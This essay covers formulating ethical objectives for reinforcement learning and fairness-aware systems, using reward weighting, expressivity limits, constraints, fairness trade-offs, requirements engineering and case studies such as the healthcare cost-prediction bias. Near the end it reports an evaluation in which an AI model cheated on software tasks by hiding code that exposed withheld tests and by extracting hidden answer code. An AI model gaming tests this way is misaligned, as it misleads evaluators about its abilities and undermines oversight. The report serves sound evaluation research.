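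A well-known weakness of adding up weighted rewards is that some compromises between objectives are not optimal at any weight. Suppose three policies have task and ethical totals of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). A designer might prefer the middle one, but no ethical weight $w$ makes it optimal. At $w=1$, for example, it scores 8 and the other two score 10. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain why it does not affect their ethical policies. An ethical policy has the highest possible ethical total, like (0, 10), so a large enough weight can always make it optimal. The theorem works because it gives ethics complete priority. A designer who wanted to trade some ethical reward for a better result on the task might find that no weight produces the right balance.

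### Several values in order

Civility is a single value, and most moral problems involve more than one. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu et al., 2026) extends the method to several ranked values. It tests the method on a simulated car whose values are safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own goal). It reports that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the order of the values.

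An earlier workshop version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), gives a proof. A value system is a set of values with a complete ranking, in which the value of achievement may never rank first. An ethical policy does as well as possible on the top value. Among the policies that tie on that value, it does as well as possible on the next, and so on. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

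The paper's small example has four actions and three values, with value 3 ranked first, then value 1, then value 2.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Score with weights 3, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 |

B and C tie on value 3, and C does better on value 1. The weighted scores give the four actions the same order as the ranking. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for any number of values in a finite problem. For two values, it uses the same kind of ratio as before. For three, the designer first combines the two lower values into a single reward, then treats that reward as the lower of two values. Repeating this step handles more than three values.

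In the workshop paper's car example, the car has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians, whose movements are partly random, and without driving over bumpy ground. A policy that pursues only achievement scores 10 on achievement but −20 and −7.5 on the other two values. The ethical policy scores 6, 0 and 0. The algorithm finds that weights of 1 for achievement and 0.75 and 0.55 for the other values are enough to make the ethical policy the only optimal one. The other two values rank above achievement but have smaller weights. The weights depend on the size of the rewards, so they don't show the moral ranking.

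Ranking values in this way is a strong moral commitment, since the smallest gain in safety outweighs any amount of comfort or achievement. The simulated car can avoid every penalty and still reach its destination, so it gives up little because of the ranking. If every trip carried even a tiny risk to pedestrians, the ethical policy under the same ranking would be to stay parked.

Obtaining the guarantee also takes a lot of computing. On test grids with seven positions along each dimension and one dimension per value, the algorithm took about 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven. Almost all of this time went into computing the convex hull, which doesn't depend on how the values are ranked. If a society reorders its values, the designer can reuse the hull and find new weights in a fraction of a second.

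### Five agents and a donation box

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The 2023 multi-agent paper proves a guarantee for a family of games in which some agents can fulfil the shared ethical objective for everyone, just as not every passer-by has to jump into a pond to save someone from drowning. Its example is the Ethical Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples to survive. According to Mayoral-Macau, the method could handle only a three-by-four grid with two agents.

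Mayoral-Macau and colleagues scale the game up to five agents and more than $10^{64}$ states, and the agents can see only part of the grid. Efficient agents succeed in picking up an apple 85% of the time and inefficient ones 15% of the time. Each agent needs 40 apples to survive a 500-step season. Agents can donate apples to a shared box, and the inefficient ones can't survive unless the efficient ones help.

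An agent gains 1 in task reward for each apple it gathers. It loses 1 for each step it spends below 40 apples and 1 for each apple it donates. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking one from the box when the agent already has enough. If the ethical reward has weight $w$, donating a surplus apple adds $-1 + 0.7w$ to the combined reward, which is positive only if $w$ is above about 1.43.

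Computing the convex hull is infeasible at this size, so the researchers search for the weight by trial and error. They first train a reference policy with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first. They then choose a weight between 0 and 10, train agents on the combined reward, and compare the agents' total ethical reward with that of the reference policy. If the difference is less than 4, they try a smaller weight, and otherwise a larger one. After six rounds, they arrived at a weight of 2.5 for a population with two efficient agents and 1.71875 for one with four.

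As a final test, they trained new agents in the two finished environments with a different algorithm, in which each agent learns independently. The table shows how often all five agents survived.

| Policy | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Trained in the ethical environment | 100% | 98% |
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |

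This is good evidence that the weights work for an algorithm that wasn't used to choose them, although it covers only one other algorithm and one game. In the single-agent theory, once the weight is large enough, raising it further doesn't change which policies are optimal. But in the experiment, weights of 5 and above hurt the agents' own returns and improved their ethical returns only slightly, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues look for the lowest weight that works.

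Their formal definition is also weaker than Theorem 1. It requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium of the finished environment is ethical and gives the agents the best individual returns that ethics allows, so other equilibria may be unethical. Suppose two delivery firms each decide whether to respect the school closure. If both respect it, each scores 3, and if both ignore it, each scores 2. If only one respects it, that firm loses its customers and scores 0, while the other scores 2. Neither firm gains by changing alone, whether both respect the closure or both ignore it. This environment fits the pattern of the definition, yet two competent learners could still settle on driving past the school. The definition corresponds to the weak version of the sufficiency claim, in which some solution is ethical.

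Even successful runs did not benefit all agents equally. In the population with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent averaged a return of −18.10 on its own task, compared with −7.93 under the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather more apples in the same time, which left fewer for the inefficient agents. An agent loses 1 for every step it spends below the survival threshold, so the inefficient agent probably took longer to reach it.

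The test for an acceptable weight could not detect this because it adds up the ethical rewards of all five agents, and the totals were almost the same for the learned policy (about 29.3) and the reference policy (about 29.1). The ethical reward counts donations and wrongful withdrawals but has no term for how long the weakest agent goes hungry.

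## Which ethical requirements a problem statement can express

The proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assumes that the ethical rewards are already correct. Whether anyone can write correct rewards depends on the two premises that the deduction did not use: that the formulation can express the requirement, and that at least one candidate satisfies it.

### Always go in the same direction

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept and has to convey them to a learner, Bob, through a reward. The reward is Markov, so it depends only on the current state and action. It expresses Alice's set of acceptable policies if exactly those policies are optimal under it.

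For some sets, no such reward exists. For example, suppose a robot on a grid may go north, east, south or west, as long as it always goes in the same direction. If a reward makes both "always north" and "always east" optimal, then going north must be exactly as good as going east in every square. A robot that goes north from one square and east from the next is therefore also optimal, although it changes direction.

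Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the exact condition. A set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward if and only if there is a non-empty list of permitted actions $o(s)$ for each state $s$, and the set consists of exactly those policies $\pi$ for which

$$\operatorname{supp}\pi(s)\subseteq o(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}\pi(s)$ is the set of actions that $\pi$ takes with positive probability in state $s$. A reward of 0 for each listed action and −1 for any other ensures that only policies that always choose listed actions achieve the maximum return from every state. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given Markov reward have the same action values, so the list for each state consists of its highest-value actions, and any way of choosing among them is optimal. A Markov reward can therefore rule out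 individual actions in each state, but not a combination of actions that it permits separately.

Alice wants the solutions to be exactly the acceptable policies, but the sufficiency claim requires only that every solution be acceptable, $S(C)\subseteq E$. For example, a designer who rewards only going north gets a robot that never changes direction. The robot loses three permitted options, which is a problem if the parcel has to go east, but no solution is unethical.

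Skalse and Abate's condition also shows when a designer can do this. If at least one acceptable policy is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state, the designer can list only those actions and make that policy the only optimal one. Otherwise, no Markov reward can give the guarantee, because picking one listed action in each state always produces a deterministic optimal policy.

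The designer can often recover the lost options by describing the states in more detail. If the state records the direction of the robot's first move as well as its position, the list for every later state contains only that direction, and all four directions are available at the start. This requires about four times as many states. Nashed and colleagues observe that ethical norms often depend on details that the task does not require. Without these details, a policy cannot distinguish situations that are nearly equivalent for the task but very different morally. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of details, so designers have a reason to leave them out.

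Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a given set of acceptable policies or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in exactly one action. They tested it in small environments on 200 random sets of policies per setting, and in nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These figures provide little evidence about real ethical requirements, which are not random. They also measure Alice's stricter demand. Because all the policies in the experiment are deterministic, every set would pass the weaker test if one ignores differences in states that the agent never reaches.

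A reward that works in one environment may not work in another. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep return possible but not to actually return. A designer with a complete map can find the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But a door that opens only one way in one building may open both ways in another, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses an instruction of this kind in every environment. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for sets of policies, showing that several environments may each have a reward that works even though no single reward works in all of them.

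### A lottery between two patients

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it, and the hospital holds that fairness requires giving each an equal chance. There is one state and there are two actions, with reward $r_1$ for treating the first patient and $r_2$ for treating the second. A policy that treats the first patient with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

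$$p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2.$$

If $r_1$ is larger, the best policy is $p=1$, and if $r_2$ is larger, it is $p=0$. The lottery, $p=\tfrac12$, is optimal only if the two rewards are equal, and then every value of $p$ gives the same total. Any reward that makes the lottery optimal therefore also makes "always treat the first patient" optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

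Here the designer cannot preserve the guarantee by excluding some acceptable policies, because the lottery is the only acceptable one. Many learners break ties by choosing the first action on their list. If the hospital lists patients alphabetically, such a learner will solve its problem correctly and still treat Adams instead of Young every time.

A hospital that accepts "first come, first served" has an acceptable deterministic policy, so it can have the guarantee. If the hospital insists on a lottery, it can move the randomness from the policy into the environment. A clerk tosses a coin to select a patient, and the result becomes part of the state. The reward is 0 for treating the selected patient and −1 for treating the other, so the only optimal policy is to treat the selected patient. This works if the agent can't influence the toss or ask for another one, and if someone has foreseen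 that the case needs a coin toss.

### Constraints outside the reward

Skalse and Abate's results give another reason to look beyond a single reward. Because learners in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, they mostly use a stricter test, that the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. They prove that a single reward can pass this test only when the designer combines the separate objectives as a weighted sum. It therefore cannot give ethics complete priority over the task, except in degenerate cases.

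This is consistent with Theorem 1 of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which concerns only the policies at the top of the ranking. Suppose a fast lawful route scores 10 on the task, a slow lawful route scores 0, and a route through the school closure scores 12 with an ethical penalty of 1. Any weight above 2 on the penalty makes the fast lawful route the only optimum. Now suppose a lorry uses the closed street one morning in a thousand and the fast lawful route otherwise. Its expected task score is 10.002 and its expected penalty is 0.001. If ethics has complete priority, this lorry should rank below one that always takes the slow lawful route, which requires a weight above 10,002. For a lorry that breaks the rule one morning in a million, the weight would have to exceed ten million. Because violations can always be made rarer, no finite weight ranks every such lorry below the slow lawful one.

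One remedy is to set limits on expected totals, as in a constrained MDP. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies sets of rewards with a minimum threshold for each. If one reward counts treatments of the first patient, another counts treatments of the second, and both thresholds are 0.5, only the lottery meets both. If the hospital would accept any chance of treatment between 45% and 55% for each patient, it can set both thresholds at 0.45.

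Miura also proves when this method works for a finite list of acceptable and unacceptable policies. The proof represents each policy by the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no unacceptable policy is a weighted average of acceptable ones in this representation. The number of rewards need not exceed the number of unacceptable policies. When all the listed policies are deterministic, the condition holds as long as no acceptable policy has the same action counts as an unacceptable one.

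A hospital robot passes the rooms of two on-call nurses every night and must wake exactly one of them. Any single reward that makes both "wake the first" and "wake the second" optimal also makes it optimal to wake both or neither. Miura solves a problem of the same form, with a discount factor of 0.9, by requiring the discounted count of one action to lie between 2 and 8. In the nurses' case, these bounds would rule out waking nobody, which gives a count of 0, and waking both, which gives 10, but allow the two acceptable policies, which give about 5.3 and 4.7.

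But a robot that tosses a separate coin at each door also has a count of 5, so it is feasible too. On a quarter of nights it wakes both nurses, and on another quarter it wakes neither. Its action counts are the average of the two acceptable policies' counts, so any thresholds of this kind that admit both policies also admit this robot. The designer can again give up an option by requiring the robot to wake the first nurse, or can record in the state whether the robot has already woken someone.

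Other requirements concern the order of events. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a home-care robot whose mission is to remind someone to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast, as quickly as possible. But under social norms, breakfast should follow the shower on most days, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. They express the mission in the reward and the norms as formulas in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. An obligation can contain a statement such as "with probability at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches the goal and avoids the pit". A policy is feasible if the statement is true of an agent that follows it, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest reward.

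Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a feasible policy and changes the action in one state at a time. It makes a change only if the expected reward rises and the probability of satisfying the formula stays high enough. They state a theorem that the result is feasible and locally optimal, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. In their larger test environment, the algorithm stopped at a feasible policy that was not the best, so the robot would earn less reward than it could but still respect the norm.

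However, the proof that every change preserves feasibility seems to have a gap. The algorithm checks a new action using probabilities calculated for the old policy. Suppose a robot must eventually bring a patient her medicine, and from the corridor it can go either to her room or to a charging station, which leads back to the corridor. As long as the robot's policy in the corridor is to go to her room, it is also certain to reach her from the charging station, so a switch to the charging station passes the check. If charging earns a reward, the robot will then go back and forth between the corridor and the charger forever. In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas also check the final policy against the formula. This would catch the error, and any designer who uses the method should do the same.

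The logic can state that each patient must have a 0.5 probability of treatment. But the algorithm considers only deterministic policies, so it can't find one that meets this requirement unless the environment provides a source of randomness, such as a coin flip.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, propose a more general separation. Their system has a decision-making model for the task, an ethical context with the information that moral evaluation needs, and a moral principle. As the same researchers define it in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, the moral principle $\rho$ assigns "true" or "false" to each policy. Writing $V^\pi$ for the task value of policy $\pi$, the problem is

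$$\max_{\pi} V^\pi\quad\text{subject to }\rho(\pi).$$

For the lorry, the context could list the streets and hours of school closures, and the principle could allow only policies that never enter a closed street. If a new school opens, the firm changes the context. If the firm starts paying a bonus for early deliveries, it changes the task model. A larger bonus might require a larger ethical weight, but the principle excludes the same policies whatever the bonus.

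Svegliato and colleagues develop versions for divine command theory (an act is right if it obeys a divine command), prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them) and virtue ethics. They tested the approach in driving simulations and in a user study with planning and robotics experts. Because $\rho$ evaluates whole policies, it can express requirements that lists of permitted actions cannot, including "always go in the same direction" and, if the model allows random policies, the lottery. However, with only a yes-or-no test of whole policies, a planner may have to try them one by one, and a grid with ten squares and four directions has 1,048,576 deterministic policies. In practice, a designer needs a principle with enough structure for a planner to exploit, which brings back some of the limits on what the principle can express.

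### Ethical on average or in every episode

An agent can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in some episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task. The robot that tosses a coin at each door meets its limits on average but fails on half of all nights, and a limit on average trips past the school still lets the lorry through on some mornings. Suppose one agent commits one violation in each of ten episodes, while another commits none in nine episodes and ten in the last. Both average one violation per episode, and both receive the same total penalty if the penalty per violation is fixed, but only the first agent never commits more than one violation in an episode.

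Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, test how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game. In one of their dilemmas, an agent can get food easily by killing harmless creatures such as cows, or less easily by growing plants. Each killing is a violation. They compare agents trained with a fixed ethical weight, agents trained with a limit on the average number of violations, and agents whose training scores each episode separately. If an episode has a game score of $R$ and $v$ violations, and the agent has a budget of $k$ violations, its training score is

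$$\sigma\big(12\,(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R-v,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth step that is close to 1 for clearly positive inputs and close to 0 for clearly negative ones. With a budget of one, an episode with a game score of 34 and one violation is worth about 32.9. With two violations, the same episode is worth about −1.9, and good conduct in other episodes does not restore the lost credit.

The table compares agents with similar average game scores. The last column averages the number of violations over the worst tenth of episodes.

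| Training | Average game score | Episodes with at least one violation | Episodes with more than one violation | Violations in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the methods look similar on average but differ sharply per episode. The fixed-weight agent also commits nearly twice as many violations per step overall, so more bad episodes are to be expected, which makes the contrast with it less informative. The agent with the average limit is a fairer comparison because its overall violation rate is about the same as the per-episode agent's. The per-episode agent's improvement over it is real but small. The difference is much larger in a second dilemma, about cutting down too many trees,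 where the per-episode agent exceeds one violation in 10% of episodes and the agent with the average limit does so in 55%. But one of the three training runs collapsed in that dilemma, and Singh and colleagues regard it as a weaker test in other respects.

The per-episode agent also kills in more episodes than the agent with the average limit, because its budget permits one killing per episode. Someone who thinks even one killing is wrong would need to set the budget to zero. Agents trained with a zero budget killed in almost no episodes and scored 30.9, compared with 37.1 for agents without any ethical training, which killed in 95% of episodes.

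An agent must know how much of its budget remains to stay within it, so Singh and colleagues add the running totals to its observations. Once the state includes these totals, the change in the training score at each step is an ordinary Markov reward. A reward can therefore express a per-episode budget, like the rule about going in one direction, if the state records the relevant history. Agents that had the running totals but trained on a fixed weight behaved like other fixed-weight agents, so the extra information alone did not produce the result.

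Even the per-episode agent exceeded its budget in 0.4% of episodes, because it maximises an expected score and neither its training nor its behaviour is perfect. If a requirement allows no exceptions, the designer needs a constraint that applies at every step and removes the forbidden action once the agent has used up its budget.

### Requirements that exclude each other

Stricter requirements increase the risk that no candidate meets them all. The best-known example comes from fairness research. As Nashed and colleagues explain, some definitions of fairness are meant to ensure that a prediction means the same thing for every group, and others that groups suffer comparable errors. Both aims seem reasonable, and a designer might well require both.

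Suppose the council wants its school-street camera to treat vehicles from two districts alike. The base rate, which is the share of vehicles without an exemption, is 50% for vehicles from the north district and 20% for those from the south. These rates depend on what the council chooses to detect, and it makes that choice before considering equal treatment. The council requires a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both districts.

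Of 100 northern vehicles, 50 have no exemption, and the camera catches 40 of them. With a precision of 0.8, those 40 are 80% of its flags, so it flags 50 vehicles in total, 10 of them wrongly. That is 10 of the 50 exempt vehicles, a false positive rate of 20%. Of 100 southern vehicles, 20 have no exemption, and the camera catches 16. At the same precision, it flags 20 vehicles in total, 4 of them wrongly, which is 4 of the 80 exempt vehicles, or 5%. An exempt driver from the north is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from the south.

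The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova stated the general relationship. With a base rate of $p$,

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{false negative rate}).$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, and it differs whenever their base rates do. When the base rates differ, a camera that catches any offenders can have equal false positive rates only if its precision is 1, meaning that it never flags an exempt vehicle. For a camera with lower precision, no algorithm can satisfy all three equalities, so a problem statement that requires them has no solution.

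The council therefore has to give up one of the three. The table shows an example of each choice, with the northern figure first.

| Equality given up | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5% |
| Precision | 89% and 67% | 20% and 20% | 10% and 10% |
| False negative rate | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% | 5% and 5% |

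In the second row, an official who sees a flag on a southern vehicle has much less reason to believe it. In the third, the camera misses four out of five northern offenders. The council can't use the identity to decide which of these is least unfair, because that is a moral question. It could also allow differences up to a limit, but it would have to decide what limit is acceptable.

When the council writes its requirements as hard constraints, the software finds no solution, which reveals the conflict. If the council instead adds a penalty for each difference between the districts, some camera setting always has the best score. The software then returns a compromise that depends on the sizes of the penalties, and the council may never learn that its requirements were incompatible.

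## Whether the stated problem is the right one

Suppose the council chooses one definition of fairness and finds a camera setting that satisfies it. The list of exempt vehicles may still be out of date, or the vehicles without permits may never have been the main danger to the children. A problem can express its requirements and have a solution, and still rest on false assumptions about the world or have the wrong goal. In either case, an algorithm that solves the problem perfectly will return something its designer did not want.

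### What a specification needs from the world

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that works out what a system has to achieve. Zave and Jackson set out their terms in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises them for students. A requirement describes how the customer would like the world to be because of the machine, and a domain assumption describes how the world is regardless of it. A specification describes something engineers can implement directly that helps satisfy the requirement. Zave and Jackson's definition of a solution resembles the argument from six premises.

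Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

$$E,\,S\vdash R.$$

Here $E$ stands for the domain assumptions, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. $R$ must follow from $E$ and $S$ without further knowledge of the environment.

In Jackson's example, lift passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read sensors. The engineers therefore need facts about the shaft. A sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the controller switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car travels 14 inches instead, it stops almost six inches too high. The controller still switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, so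 it meets its specification, and a programmer who checks the code against that specification will find nothing wrong.

The false assumption can concern something that seems unrelated to the task. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes software that should release a car's handbrake when the driver wants to leave. Software can't detect what a driver wants, so the engineers make it release the brake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator to leave. However, the engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the software can release the brake of a car whose driver wants to stay put. The paper also mentions an Airbus A320 that had a serious incident while landing in the rain at Warsaw. A possible cause is that its braking logic relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane was moving along the runway,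 which they don't always do when the tyres slide on water.

Some assumptions are safer to rely on than others. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes laws of nature, hypotheses that usually hold, and expectations about what people will do, which the machine can't enforce. The route planner depends mostly on expectations, such as the school keeping its published hours.

Jackson adds that $E$ has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and that the machine may change the environment in ways that are hard to predict. He gives traffic patterns and human habits as notorious examples. Little changes if one firm's planner avoids Beacon Road at 8:30, but if every firm's planner does, the lorries may all use the next street, where some of the children walk. The planners would have chosen that street on the assumption that it was quiet, and their combined traffic would make it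 busy.

This framework gives supporters of the sufficiency claim much of what they want. Jackson points out that a specification lets programmers reason about the software without mentioning the customer's requirement or the environment. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson regard requirements engineering as complete once the engineers have found suitable assumptions and a suitable specification. Implementing the specification is then largely a technical matter.

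But the deduction can't establish $E$. Jackson warns that the physical world, unlike a computer, is informal, and that any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Engineers can prove that the lorry will avoid the arriving children if the school opens at nine, but someone has to ask the school whether it does.

### How better leads became a credit score

False assumptions are easiest to discuss when the goal is clear, but in many projects the goal changes while people turn it into something an algorithm can work on. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one author worked as a data scientist, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote more than 400 pages of notes.

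A subsidiary, referred to as CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the contact information of people with poor or limited credit who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp's project manager hoped that data science could improve the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. This kind of data science requires a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. Nobody had recorded lead quality, so the team worked through several definitions of it.

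| Definition of a good lead | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| It brings the dealer business | Nobody could measure this directly |
| A particular dealer would finance it | Few dealers shared their approval decisions |
| The person's credit score is above 500 | The models could not sort the people close to 500 |

The last step came about for practical reasons. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, but its suppliers drew the ranges differently. One used 476 to 525, for example, and another used 451 to 500. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. With a single threshold, the data scientist no longer had to reconcile most of the ranges. But the range from 476 to 525 still contained people on both sides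 of the threshold, and his models could separate them only slightly better than chance. CarCorp eventually halted the project.

Changing the target also changed who would be treated well. Under the dealer-matching version, someone with a score of 480 still had a chance if some dealer tended to finance people like them. Under the threshold version, CarCorp would never recommend that person. Matching, however, follows the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas a threshold might lead dealers to consider customers they would previously have ignored. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. The team never debated the question, and the choice depended instead on the available data, the cost of buying more, and the type of task that algorithms handle well.

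Passi and Barocas see the ethical stakes in this work because what a model predicts can make it unfair, even if its predictions are accurate. An employer that looks for "good" applicants by predicting sales figures may have chosen a quality that is unevenly distributed between groups. Arrest records, a common stand-in for crime, misstate its true rate in a racially biased way. If the test data contain the same error, the model's measured accuracy will not reveal it. A target can also be harder to predict for one group than for another, so the model makes more mistakes about people in the harder-to-predict group.

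CarCorp is one case, and its model was never good enough to use, so the study can't show how much harm such choices cause. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company, which makes the case less likely to be an exception. But they chose it because problem formulation was especially visible there.

### Predicting cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the effects of a widely used American healthcare model with a badly chosen target. Health systems buy this kind of software to identify patients with complex needs so that they can receive additional help. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

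Algorithms that score patients' health risks are usually proprietary, so researchers who find a disparity can often only guess at its cause, but Obermeyer and colleagues had detailed data on one in live use. They compared Black and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted healthcare costs rather than illness. Black patients have unequal access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on White patients with the same needs.

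Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The choice of target therefore cut the number of Black patients the software selected by more than half.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost will rank the first patient far above the second, so making the algorithm's predictions more accurate cannot correct the ranking. In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that help should go to the people who need it most, and the specification was to rank people by predicted cost. Meeting the requirement this way depended on the assumption that people with equal needs cost the same, which was false for the patients who already had less access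 to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that cost looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, which made the error hard to notice. An inspector who checked only whether the model predicted cost well for both groups could have approved it. The error starts with the quantity the model predicts, so the council's problem of conflicting fairness measures plays no part here.

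Predicting illness directly may not fix the problem, because illness also reaches the database through contact with doctors. If the second patient has no diagnosis because she never got an appointment, a model that predicts recorded diagnoses will underrate her needs too. Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints the study alongside a 2020 response in *Nature* by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus want designers to draw up a causal model, a diagram of which factors influence which. For a model of health needs, designers would have to state how access to care affects costs, even if they have no data on access, and then test how much their conclusions change under different assumptions about it. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge but does not remove the need for them. Kusner and Loftus concede that many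 causal models can fit the same dataset, so designers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

Kusner and Loftus also suggest that a rotating panel of people affected by such systems should investigate the systems' effects, and that some problems should not be automated. For example, they expect a more accurate predictive policing model to leave many ethical concerns about the criminal legal system unresolved.

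### Correct solutions to a wrongly stated problem

People can formulate a bad problem knowingly, or at least without caring who loses. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities calculate how much of a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A university that charges $20,000 a year can give one full scholarship to a student who needs it, or four $5,000 discounts to wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students would each pay $15,000 a year, for a total of $240,000 over four years. If the problem is to maximize the return on financial aid, the four discounts are the correct answer. One critic they quote finds the ethical fault in the question, and notes that asking for the most diverse student body with a given graduation rate would have produced different results.

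AI researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system achieves its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. The result is a correct solution to a wrongly stated problem. The candidate belongs to $S(C)$, but the designer wouldn't have wanted it. Suppose the delivery firm defines "late" as "more than an hour after the promised time" and asks for as few late deliveries as possible. If the planner also sets the promised times, it can promise every parcel for 11 at night so that no delivery counts as late.

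Specification gaming has made it difficult to measure what recent models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about tests METR had kept from it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

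The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it without data on several informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, so the highest figure is probably a poor measure of the model's skill.

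The hidden tests resemble the lift and the handbrake. Passing a test is good evidence that software works if the programmer can't see the test. Once the model can see the tests, meeting the specification "pass the tests" no longer implies meeting the requirement "write software that works". Someone who wants to keep using those tests has to hide them better, so that the assumption that the model can't see them is true again.

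METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows, so it includes more than specification gaming. If the instructions prohibit reading the hidden files, a model that reads them has not solved the problem as stated, though it may have solved the problem as scored if the scoring program checks only the output. METR's figures don't separate these cases, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from badly stated tasks and how much from a model ignoring well-stated ones. METR suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. A clearer formulation might therefore reduce cheating, but METR does not report by how much.

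### Problems that change as people work on them

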